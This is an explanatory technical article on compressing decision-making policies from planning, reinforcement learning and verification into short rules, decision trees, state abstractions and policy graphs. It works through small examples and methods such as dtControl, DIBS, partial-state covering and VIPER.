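# Compressing policies into concise rules: faithfulness, abstraction and transfer to new planning problems

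## What is a policy, and what does it mean to compress one?

A policy assigns an action to every situation that a decision-maker may face. Automated planning derives policies from a description of the available actions and their effects, reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and formal verification computes them from a mathematical model of a system and a specification that the system must satisfy. Verification researchers more often call a policy a "controller", "strategy" or "scheduler". Policies can be enormous. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers stored as tables with millions of rows, which are hard to fit on small embedded devices and which even domain experts cannot follow. Compressing a policy means replacing it with a shorter description, such as a handful of rules that a person can read.

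### States, actions and policies

The children's board game First Orchard is a convenient example. The players try to collect all the fruit from four trees, each bearing four pieces of one kind, before a raven reaches the orchard. Each round, a player rolls a six-sided die. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the player picks one piece of that kind if any remains. One face moves the raven a step closer. The last shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to introduce Storm, a program that computes the best achievable probabilities in models of this kind.

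A *state* records everything that affects what can happen next. In this game, that is the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the latest roll. The state omits the number of players because they all play on the same side. An *action* is a move available in a state. Players have more than one action to choose from only when the die shows the basket.

Together, these make a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. The problem also needs an objective, such as reaching a goal state or collecting as much reward as possible. In its simplest form, a policy is a function π: S → A. Its *value* is the probability of reaching the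 goal, or the expected total reward, when a player starts in the initial state and follows π. The best policy for First Orchard wins with probability 0.6314.

A smaller version of the game, with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a four-sided die, has only 90 states and can be checked by hand. Suppose one tree holds two pieces, the other holds one, the raven is two steps away, and the die shows the basket. Picking from the fuller tree leaves one piece of each kind and a 19/24 chance of winning, about 0.79. Emptying the other tree leaves two pieces of the same kind and a 20/27 chance, about 0.74, because rolling the empty tree's fruit now does nothing. The optimal policy therefore picks from the fuller tree. Storm makes the same kind of comparison throughout the full game, and its policy is a list with an entry for each of the 22,469 states.

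A *plan* is more rigid than a policy because it fixes the sequence of actions in advance. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, explains that such a sequence is as good as any alternative when the agent knows the initial state and can perfectly predict every effect and every outside event. Chance makes such prediction impossible, as in an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first earns 20 for certain. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states, each with a different right second move, which earns 30, while the wrong one earns nothing. A plan that starts with "up" therefore earns 15 on average, whatever its second move, so the best fixed plan earns 20. A policy that goes up first and then chooses its second move based on the state earns 30 every time.

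Planning researchers also separate what a family of problems has in common from what is particular to one of them. A *domain* fixes the types of object, the facts that can hold of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. An *instance* adds particular objects, an initial state and a goal. Loosely speaking, the rules of First Orchard are a domain, and the small and the full game are two of its instances, although classical planning assumes that actions have no random effects. Without randomness, a plan does solve an instance, but only that one. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the task of a *general policy* as reaching a goal from the initial state of every instance in a collection, even though the objects, their number and the goals may all differ. *Learning General Policies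 From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) uses a slightly looser notion of policy, a set of allowed transitions between states, so several moves may be acceptable in the same situation. Such a policy solves an instance if following allowed transitions for as long as possible always ends in a goal after finitely many steps.

### The forms a policy can take

A policy under any of these definitions can be written down in different ways. The most literal is a lookup table with one row per state. A table can represent any policy exactly, but it has no structure to help a reader understand the policy, and it is useless for a new instance whose states are not in the table.

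A neural network replaces the rows of a table with a formula with many numerical weights. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) describe the network's design as defining a class of policies, with each setting of the weights specifying one policy in that class. Some designs accept instances of any size. For example, Aichmüller and colleagues use a graph neural network, which computes by passing messages between the objects in a state, so the same weights apply to five objects or to several hundred. Such a network is already a compressed policy compared with a table for a large instance, but a person can't read it.

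A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes/no tests. Each inner node holds a test on the state, such as "x ≤ 2", and each leaf holds an action. To find the action for a state, one starts at the root and follows the answers down to a leaf. Each leaf covers a block of states. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) add a convention that makes trees considerably smaller. If a leaf names an action that is unavailable in the state, the policy picks an available one at random, so the tree doesn't need tests to determine which actions are available.

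*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the *decision list*, a form without branching. It is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), each a test and an output, in which the last test is always true. The list returns the output paired with the first test that the input passes. Rivest describes this as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early in the list and the default comes last. His outputs were 0 and 1, but they can also be actions. For planning, *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022) uses *lifted* decision lists, whose rules contain variables instead of named objects. A rule about "some package p that the agent is carrying" applies to problems with three packages or three hundred. These lists may lack a default, in which case the policy has no action for some states.

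Programs are the richest of these forms. A programmatic policy is written in a language that its designers choose for the task, which may include conditionals, loops and memory. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of a policy for leaving a tight parking space. It has a few modes, such as "forward and left" and "back and right", and switches from one to the other when the car in front comes too close. The action depends on the current mode as well as the state, so a plain function from states to actions cannot express this policy unless the state includes the mode.

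### One test in place of a table

The clearest case of compression is an artificial one from *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The MDP is a chain of k + 1 blocks, where k can be any positive whole number. Each state is a pair (m, x), where m is the block number and x is the position inside the block. Block 0 contains the initial state, the goal and a sink, which is a state that cannot be left. Every other block has two positions, x = 0 and x = 1, so the MDP has 2k + 3 states.

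At x = 0 in an ordinary block, action a moves the agent to x = 1 and action b keeps it where it is. At x = 1 in any block before the last, action a returns the agent to x = 0, while action b takes it out of the block, with a 50% chance of falling into the sink and a 50% chance of reaching the next block. Leaving the last block leads to the goal. The agent must therefore survive k − 1 exits that each carry a 50% risk, so the best achievable probability of success is 0.5^(k−1).

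The optimal policy has 2k + 3 rows as a table but only one test as a decision tree: if x = 0, take action a; otherwise take action b. Azeem and colleagues obtained this tree by solving only the smallest instance, k = 1, and giving a standard tree-learning algorithm the three state-action pairs that matter there: (0,0) with a, (1,0) with a, and (1,1) with b. The tree is optimal for every k, including k = 10¹⁵, where a table would be infeasible. The decisions carry over from small chains to large ones even though the value halves with every block added.

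The same short rule therefore compresses the policy for one instance and solves all the others. The definition of compression doesn't require this. A different rule could take b if m = 1 and x = 1, and a otherwise. On the instance k = 1, it agrees with all three pairs. On k = 3, it never reaches the goal, because an agent that reaches block 2 moves back and forth between x = 0 and x = 1 forever. The best policy for k = 3 succeeds a quarter of the time. This second rule happens to be one condition longer than the first. The central question about concise policies is whether shorter rules also tend to solve more instances outside such simple examples, and if so, why. Azeem and colleagues also examined this question on standard verification benchmarks.

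### Exact or lossy, rewritten or searched for

Compression can be lossy or exact, and "exact" can mean either that the compressed policy chooses the same action in every state or that it performs equally well. Kinská and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a place in need of repair while avoiding obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the robot sliding south. A tree that reproduces the computed optimal policy has 33 nodes. The tree can be cut to 21 nodes by ignoring states the robot never visits under that policy and making similar savings. The smaller tree has exactly the same probability of success, but it no longer matches the original policy in every state.

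Lossy compression also gives up some value. A policy π is *ε-optimal* if |V^π − V| ≤ ε, where V^π is the policy's value and V is the best achievable value, both measured from the initial state. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough for the robot's tree, which sends it up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. The same tree can be judged quite differently depending on whether loss is measured in actions (fidelity) or in results (value loss).

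Some loss may be unavoidable. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) shows that some MDPs with compact descriptions have policies whose size must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the description. The result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, does not collapse, which most complexity theorists believe.

It also matters whether one starts from a finished policy. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish the *mapping problem*, finding a small tree that represents one fixed policy, from the *synthesis problem*, finding the best policy among all those that fit in a small tree. In their example, a robot crosses a slippery maze. The unique optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best policy that fits in a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Rewriting the optimal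 policy could not produce the depth-2 tree, because that tree represents a different policy.

When several policies are optimal, compressing one chosen in advance can produce a larger decision tree than necessary, with no gain in value. Andriushchenko and colleagues found problems where one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the one Storm computes does not fit even in depth 5. In First Orchard, when two fruit trees hold equally many pieces of fruit, picking from either is equally good, and Storm breaks such ties arbitrarily. Volk and colleagues report that the default result is a decision tree with 15 layers. They obtained a small one within a minute by searching directly for a policy that fits in a small decision tree and by adding tests for whether a given kind of fruit has the most pieces remaining. Neither change would have been enough alone. The resulting policy is roughly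 to pick from the fullest fruit tree.

### Measuring size

Researchers measure the size of a policy in rules, nodes, depth or bits, and these measures do not always rank policies the same way. Node counts also depend on whether leaves are included. A binary tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves, so counting only the tests gives about half the total. Depth, the number of tests on the longest path, can rank trees in the opposite order from node count. A full tree of depth 4 has 31 nodes, whereas a tree with ten tests in a single line has depth 10 but only 21 nodes.

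Comparisons between different forms are shakier still. Rivest proved that decision lists with at most k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more besides. But the list pays for its simple shape with more complicated tests, so one rule is not equivalent to one node. *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which presents an earlier version of Kinská and colleagues' tool, compares three forms of the same controllers: the explicit table, the decision tree, and the binary decision diagram, a graph of tests on single bits in which different branches can share parts. Each form comes out smallest somewhere:

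| Controller | Rows in table | Nodes in decision diagram | Nodes in decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman.5 | 232 | 330 | 33 |
| rectangle-tireworld.11 | 241 | 498 | 373 |
| ij.10 | 1,013 | 436 | 753 |

Different representations of a policy can be compared by their size in bits. Rivest takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in a class, which is the number of bits an optimal code needs to identify one of them. For the chain with k = 10¹⁵, a table needs one bit per state, or about 250 terabytes. A tree with a single test needs at most about 52 bits, since there are k + 2 thresholds on m and x together and four ways to label the two leaves. The tree's bit count grows slowly with k, even though it always has three nodes.

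All of these measures take the set of available tests as given, which is probably their greatest weakness. "Apples have the most pieces remaining" counts as one node, although it compares four numbers. A *feature*, meaning any quantity computed from the state, can hide any amount of computation. In the extreme case, a feature that equals 1 exactly when the optimal action is *a* would reduce any two-action policy to a single test, from which the reader would learn nothing. Kinská and colleagues note that how well people can understand a tree depends on the complexity of its tests as well as its size.

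## How does a short list of rules relate to state abstraction?

A decision list assigns each state to the first rule it matches, so it divides the state space into one group per rule, plus a group for any states that match none. This grouping is a *state abstraction*, a function φ that maps each state s to a group φ(s). If π_φ gives the action for each group, the list computes π(s) = π_φ(φ(s)). The leaves of a decision tree group states in the same way.

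Conversely, choosing an action for each group of states turns a grouping into a policy, but the result is a short list of rules only if each group also has a short description. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a hallway without obstacles, N cells wide and M cells long, with the exit at the far end. Only the distance y along the hallway matters, so ignoring the position x across it reduces N × M states to M groups, each with a one-condition description such as "y = 3".

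Suppose we colour each cell in a hallway of 100 cells black or white by tossing a coin. This makes only two groups, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, and most of them take about 100 bits to describe, as many as a table with one entry per cell. Having few groups therefore doesn't guarantee short rules. Ordering the rules in a decision list helps a little, because each rule only has to pick out its group from the states that earlier rules don't cover.

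### Which states can share a group?

Researchers who study abstraction usually start from a different concern, namely which states an agent can treat as one without harm. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged earlier answers into a hierarchy of five. Their conditions use the following quantities:

- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
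- P(s, a, G) is the probability that action a leads from s into group G, which is the sum of the transition probabilities to all states in G.
- Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and following policy π afterwards. Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions, and π\*(s) is the action that achieves it.

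A toy example shows how the five conditions differ. In state A, going left ends the task with a reward of 10, and going right ends it with a reward of 4. Each state in the last column can be grouped with A under the condition in its row, but not under the condition in the row above.

| Grouping | Condition for s₁ and s₂ to share a group | State that can join A |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(s₁, a, G) = P(s₂, a, G) for every action a and group G | An exact copy of A |
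| φ_Qπ | Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action a and policy π | B: left pays 0 and leads to a room where every action pays 10; right pays 4 |
| φ_Q\* | Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a | C: left pays 0 and leads to a room where one action pays 10 and the other 0; right pays 4 |
| φ_a\* | π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂) and V\*(s₁) = V\*(s₂) | D: left pays 10; right pays 0 |
| φ_π\* | π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂) | E: left pays 6; right pays 4 |

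In state B, the reward for going left arrives a step later than in A, so the one-step models differ, but the total is 10 whatever the agent does next. In C, an optimal agent still collects 10 in the room but a careless one collects nothing, so Q\* is the same as in A but Q^π differs for some policies π. State D differs from A only in the value of the worse action. State E shares with A only that left is the better action.

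Li and colleagues proved that any grouping of states that meets one condition in the hierarchy also meets every condition below it. However, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) concludes that the step from φ_model to φ_Qπ can fail for policies that react to irrelevant differences between states. Suppose two states lead to two separate rooms that are copies of each other. The two states meet the φ_model condition, but a policy that picks the good action in one room and the bad action in the other gives them different values. The rest of the hierarchy still holds because optimal values are the same in both rooms.

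The rules of an optimal decision list are guaranteed to meet only the last condition. All the states that match one rule have the same best action, but they may differ in the value of that action, the value of the other actions and where each action leads.

### Enough for acting, too little for planning

To act, an agent only needs to find its current state's group and look up that group's action. Planning requires more, because the planner treats the groups as the states of a smaller MDP, which needs its own rewards and transitions. These are usually weighted averages over the states in each group, with weights w(s) that add up to 1. For example, the probability of moving from group G to group G′ under action a is Σ_{s∈G} w(s) P(s, a, G′).

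These averages can mislead the planner. Suppose the toy example also has a state S, where going left leads to E and going right ends the task with a reward of 7. Right is better, since E is worth only 6. The rule list "in S, go right; otherwise go left" is optimal in S, A and E. But if a planner merges A and E with equal weights, going left from the merged group appears to be worth 8. The planner therefore sends the agent left from S, and the agent earns 6 instead of 7. Merging A with D doesn't cause this error, because left is worth 10 in both states and right averages 2. If the best action has the same value throughout a group, averaging can never make a worse action look better than it.

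Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, state that the optimal policy of the smaller MDP is also optimal in the original one for the first four groupings, but not always for φ_π\*. For Q-learning, an algorithm that updates estimates of Q\* after every observed reward, the first three groupings guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. Under φ_a\* the estimates may never settle if the agent's behaviour keeps changing, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. Under φ_π\* the algorithm can settle on a suboptimal policy. The optimal policy is still available under φ_π\* but is hard to find from averaged values, so a search that tries out whole policies in the real environment may still succeed.

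Walsh and colleagues show how this affects transfer in a small grid world. A state consists of a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, and the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. Their method solves several source problems, groups the states of each, and keeps every variable that any of the groupings needs. Preserving Q\* requires X, Y and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, since the colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never optimal. Preserving the best action alone requires only X. This last grouping is the coarsest, but a planner that uses it on a new problem computes a suboptimal policy. The guarantees for the finer groupings also depend on solving enough source problems, since a rare target problem may need a variable that none of the source problems needed.

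A new goal raises the same difficulty for a list of rules. In the hallway, the shortest optimal list is a single rule, "always go up". If the goal moves to the middle row, the agent must go up from below that row and down from above it, but the old list puts all the cells in one group and doesn't separate these cases. Grouping the cells by row does separate them, and it meets the φ_model condition for both goals because the movements haven't changed and cells in the same row still earn the same rewards. A planner can therefore find the new policy using only M groups. If the goal moved to a corner, even the rows would be too coarse. Reusing a policy's groups for new goals thus requires keeping distinctions that the policy itself doesn't need, and the goals that may come up determine which ones.

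### Paying for groups with value

The conditions so far require exact equality, which few pairs of states satisfy in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed this to approximate equality. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, planning with the merged states loses at most 2εR_max/(1−γ)² in value, where R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor applied to rewards for each step of delay. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

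Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, instead made the trade-off itself the objective. They drew on rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can carry a message when some error is tolerable. Given an expert policy π_E, they look for the grouping that minimises

J(φ) = |S_φ| + β · E[V^{π_E}(s) − V^{π_φ\*}(s)].

The first term is the number of groups. The bracket is the value loss, where π_φ\* is the best policy that treats all the states in a group alike. The expectation E weights each state by how often the expert visits it, with later visits counting less. The number β sets how heavily value loss counts relative to the number of groups. At β = 10, an extra group is worth adding if it recovers more than 0.1 of expected value.

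Because they knew of no efficient way to minimise J, Abel and colleagues replaced it with

Ĵ(φ) = H(S_φ) + β · E[D_KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|φ(s)))].

H is the entropy of the groups, roughly the average number of bits needed to report which group the agent is in, so rarely visited groups add little to it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the group's action probabilities are from the expert's. They proved an upper bound that links the two objectives, though they call the part about the number of groups relatively loose. The second objective penalises departures from the expert's actions, which makes it closer to fidelity than to value loss. If two actions are equally good and the expert prefers one, the objective penalises a grouping that ignores that preference, even though ignoring it loses no value.

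The DIBS algorithm (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction) starts by assigning states to groups at random and then repeats three steps. First, it moves each state s to the group g with the highest score log ρ(g) − β · D_KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|g)), where ρ(g) is the share of visits that fall in g. Next, it recomputes these shares. Finally, it sets each group's policy to the average of the expert's action probabilities over the group's states, weighted by visits. The first term of the score favors groups with more visits, and the second favors groups whose policy is close to the expert's in state s. The algorithm stops when no change exceeds a small threshold, and its solution may be only locally optimal.

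Abel and colleagues tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid divided by walls, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. At β = 0, the algorithm put all the states in one group and lost about 0.45 in value. Two groups were enough for a policy almost as good as the expert's, provided the policy could choose actions at random. At β = 1, the algorithm produced four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement. At β = 20, it produced many more, with no further gain in value.

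In Abel's account of the experiments, the groups from β = 1 also helped Q-learning the most when it had only 100 episodes. With 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original states eventually overtook every grouped version. The four groups come close to φ_π\*, for which Q-learning has no guarantee, so a missing guarantee doesn't mean learning will fail in a particular task.

DIBS learns its groups of states from an expert's actions, so the groups depend on the expert's goal. *Learning discrete state abstractions with deep variational inference* (2020) makes this criticism and trains its groups to predict learned Q-values instead. Abel also tried to address this by running DIBS separately for a goal in each of the four corners and merging two states only if all four groupings merged them. At β = 10 this left large regions of merged states, but at β = 20 only a few small ones remained.

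Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, removes the expert and compresses actions along with states. The same action can have different labels in different states. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. The new objective is

I(S̄; S) + λ · I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β · Δ̄.

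The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state S̄ retains about the real state S. The second, weighted by λ, is the number of further bits that the abstract action Ā retains about the state and action. Δ̄ is the average distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it after compression. Two pairs are close if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states, so the distance approximates the φ_model condition, with actions matched by their effects.

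The method is "adaptive" because it changes β during planning. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of two errors, one from not yet having solved the simplified problem and one from the simplification itself. The method starts with a small β and a coarse abstraction. It raises β when the first error has shrunk to about the size of the second, because more planning at that resolution would gain little.

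Rosas compared the result with exact merging in three small tasks. In Taxi, the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey, it needs a key to pass a door. The percentages show the effective number of state-action pairs that remain. For the adaptive method, this number is computed from the retained bits at the first point where its policy performed optimally.

| Task | Original pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact merging of state-action pairs | Adaptive method |
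|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact merging of states saved nothing in any of the three tasks. The adaptive method saved mostly on states in Four Rooms, mostly on actions in Taxi, and on both in DoorKey. It could save more than exact merging because it kept only enough information for an optimal policy in the current task, which again makes its groups less suitable for other goals.

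Neither Rosas's objective nor DIBS penalises the length of a group's description. Both penalise a group of scattered cells as much as a tidy row that the agent visits equally often, so a good score doesn't imply short rules. Rosas looked for readable descriptions in SysAdmin, a task about keeping a ring of computers running. With two to seven machines, the abstract states shared about 1.2 bits with the pattern of failures among neighbouring triplets, and about 1 bit with the number of failed machines. These features are natural candidates for the tests in a rule list, though the experiment didn't produce a rule list.

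### Where a policy leads

Rules give the action for each state, but the reader must work out the consequences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes interpretable policies, such as rules and trees, from policy summaries, which give an overview of what an agent can do. A summary may consist of selected state-action sequences or a few critical states.

*Abstract policy graphs* combine features of both, although Saulières classes them with the interpretable policies. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) defines such a graph as a Markov chain over groups of states. Each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike, labelled with the action the policy takes there, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Without randomness, two states belong to the same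 node if the policy takes the same sequence of actions from both.

One of their examples is a manufacturing task with four items. Making item 1, the goal, requires items 3 and 4, and making item 3 requires item 4. Each step uses up its ingredients, and item 2 is unnecessary. Three rules describe the optimal policy: with items 3 and 4, make 1; otherwise, with item 4, make 3; otherwise, make 4. The graph needs four nodes before the finish:

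nothing → item 4 → item 3 → items 3 and 4 → finished

The last rule covers both "nothing" and "item 3" because the right action in each is to make item 4. The graph separates them because the first is four steps from the goal and the second is two.

To build a graph, Topin and Veloso's algorithm first groups observed states by the policy's action. It then splits a group on the yes/no feature that makes the most difference to the policy's value within it. A feature's score is the difference in average value between states with and without the feature, multiplied by √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of states that have it. The algorithm keeps splitting until no feature scores above a set threshold, then counts the observed transitions between groups. Sorting by action and then by value resembles φ_a\*, with the policy's own values in place of the optimal ones. Each group can also be described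 by its action and the features that separated it.

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on randomly generated versions of the manufacturing task. As the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. With 15 items and a tenth of the states as data, the algorithm identified which features mattered in a state with over 93% accuracy. Its predictions of future actions were consistently correct in tasks without randomness, but in tasks with randomness they became steadily less accurate further ahead, because each arrow averages over states whose real probabilities differ. The tasks favour compact graphs because they have built-in dependencies and can be solved in about two steps per item.

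A graph also depends on the environment in a way that rules do not. If making item 3 no longer used up item 4, the three rules would still be optimal and would finish a step sooner. But the graph would be wrong, because its arrow from "item 4" to "item 3" would then have to lead to "items 3 and 4".

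## How are rules extracted from a policy that already exists?

Some extraction methods start from a complete table of states and actions, like those that verification tools produce, and can rewrite it as rules that preserve every action. A neural network policy may cover too many states to list, so extraction methods for networks fit rules to examples of the network's behaviour. In some states, these rules may choose a different action from the network's.

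A small example shows what the rules should look like. A robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a depot. Three facts make up its state: whether it is holding a parcel, whether it is at the depot (if not, it is in the storeroom), and whether the door between the two rooms is open. The robot can push through a closed door. Its policy has eight rows:

| Holding | At depot | Door open | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
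| yes | yes | yes | drop |
| yes | yes | no | drop |
| yes | no | yes | move |
| yes | no | no | move |
| no | yes | yes | move |
| no | yes | no | move |
| no | no | yes | pick up |
| no | no | no | pick up |

Rows that differ only in the door always have the same action, so the door drops out. Three ordered rules reproduce the whole table:

1. If the robot is holding a parcel and is at the depot, drop.
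2. If it is neither holding a parcel nor at the depot, pick up.
3. Otherwise, move.

### Leaving facts open

*Policy-Space Search* (Messa and Pereira, 2024) compresses tables for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes with unknown probabilities. It replaces complete states with *partial states*, which fix some facts as true or false and leave the others open. For example, "holding and at depot" is a partial state that covers the first two rows of the robot's table.

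Their method handles one action at a time. For an action a, let X be the states where the policy takes a. Let Y be the states where it takes a different action, plus any states it can reach but has no action for, such as goals. The method looks for the smallest set of partial states that covers all of X and nothing in Y. To find out whether k partial states are enough, it solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Here they are all 0 or 1, and they record which facts each partial state fixes, to which value, and which states in X it covers. The program has three constraints:

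- At least one partial state covers each state in X.
- If a partial state covers a state in X, it fixes no fact to a value that the state contradicts.
- Each partial state contradicts every state in Y on at least one fact.

The method increases k from 1 until the constraints have a solution, which happens at the latest when k equals the number of states in X. Among the solutions for that k, it picks one that fixes the fewest facts, which makes the result easier to read.

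In the robot's table, "drop" and "pick up" need one partial state each. For "move", k = 1 fails. A single partial state that covers both "holding, in the storeroom" and "not holding, at the depot" has to leave both facts open, so it also covers the rows for "drop" and "pick up". k = 2 works, for a total of four partial states. The ordered list needs only three rules because "otherwise, move" applies only when the rules above it don't. Messa and Pereira's partial states have no order, so each must be correct by itself.

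The compressed policy uses as few partial states as possible while still taking the original action in every state that the original covers. The method has no polynomial bound on its running time, but most of the policies that Messa and Pereira tested took less than 40 milliseconds each to compress. In the *doors* domain, the average size fell from about 17,474 states to 18 partial states. The largest policy there had 131,070 states and took 91 seconds.

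In five of the 16 domains, however, the average size did not change. A partial state can merge only states that share an action, and planning actions usually name their objects, so "walk from position 3 to position 4" and "walk from position 4 to position 5" count as two actions. This probably explains why policies for walking along a beam kept all their rows, 453 on average. Rules with variables could merge such cases.

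Searching for a compact policy from the start can give a smaller result than compressing a finished one, as with the decision trees for the slippery maze. FOND-SAT, a planner that searches this way, found slightly smaller policies on average in seven domains and slightly larger ones in one.

### Growing a tree one test at a time

Finding the smallest decision tree for a table is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Practical tools build the tree greedily, choosing the test that looks best at each point and never revising it. Kinská and colleagues give the standard algorithm, which their dtControl tools use:

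1. If all the states in the table have the same action, make a leaf with that action.
2. Otherwise, score every available test by how mixed the actions remain on each side of it. This score is the test's *impurity*.
3. Put the test with the lowest impurity at the node, split the table, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The first version of the tool, which *dtControl* (2020) presents, measures impurity by entropy. If a share p_a of the states has action a, the entropy is −Σ p_a log₂ p_a, which is zero when all the states agree. In the robot's table, half the rows have "move" and a quarter each have "drop" and "pick up", so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Testing whether the robot is holding a parcel leaves two actions in equal numbers on each side, or 1 bit. Testing whether it is at the depot also leaves 1 bit. Testing the door leaves the same mixture as before on both sides, so the entropy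 stays at 1.5 bits and the algorithm rejects this test. If it breaks the tie in favour of "holding", it builds this tree:

- Holding?
  - Yes: at depot?
    - Yes: **drop**
    - No: **move**
  - No: at depot?
    - Yes: **move**
    - No: **pick up**

The tree has three tests and four leaves, one for each partial state. It repeats "move" because a tree has no equivalent of "otherwise".

A small change to the example makes the greedy choice fail. Suppose the robot has a single "use gripper" action that drops a parcel if it is holding one and picks one up if it isn't. The action is now "use gripper" in half the rows and "move" in the other half, and splitting on any single test, including the door, leaves them evenly mixed. The "holding" and "at depot" tests are useful only in combination, so scoring tests one at a time misses their value. If the algorithm happens to pick the door first, it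 must build the same three-test subtree on both sides. The resulting tree has seven tests and eight leaves, one for each row of the original table.

*dtControl 2.0* keeps splitting a decision tree until it reproduces the controller exactly, whereas decision trees in machine learning usually accept some errors on their training data in order to do better on new data. If the controller permits several actions in a state, the tool can also keep only one of them, which often allows much smaller trees. This is harmless for safety objectives, since every permitted action keeps the system safe, but it can break a guarantee of reaching a goal. Suppose that in each of two neighbouring cells a robot may either step into the other cell or head for the goal. If the tree prescribes the step into the other cell both times, the robot goes back and forth forever.

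### Learning from a teacher's examples

When the teacher is a neural network, the simplest approach is *behaviour cloning*, which dates from the 1980s. Researchers run the teacher, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and train a student, such as a decision tree, to predict the action from the state.

The weakness of behaviour cloning is that the records cover only states the teacher visits. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the records contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the student drifts to the edge, it has to act in a situation it has no examples of, and it may drift further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Their remedy, DAgger (short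 for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples where the student actually goes:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Train a student on the records.
3. Run the student, and ask the teacher which action it would take in each state the student visits.
4. Add these answers to the records and train a new student on all of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the student that does best in validation.

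The teacher can also take over for some steps in early rounds, because the first students make mistakes that lead to states a better student would never visit. The teacher must be available throughout to judge whether it agrees with the student's action and, if not, supply a better one (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). A neural network can easily do this thousands of times, but a human expert can't.

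DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, many wrong pushes are easy to correct, but a wrong push when the pole is about to fall forfeits all later reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call such states critical and give them more weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

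V and Q are the values under the teacher's own policy, so the weight is the value lost by taking the worst action once and then following the teacher again. In the earlier toy example with left and right moves, the weights are 10 − 4 = 6 for state A, 10 − 0 = 10 for D and 6 − 4 = 2 for E.

DAgger with this weight is called Q-DAgger, and VIPER is the version for decision trees. In each round, VIPER samples a new training set from the accumulated records in proportion to their weights. If the records contain D and E equally often, the training set will contain D about five times as often as E. VIPER then fits a tree to this set with CART, a standard greedy algorithm like the one above. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

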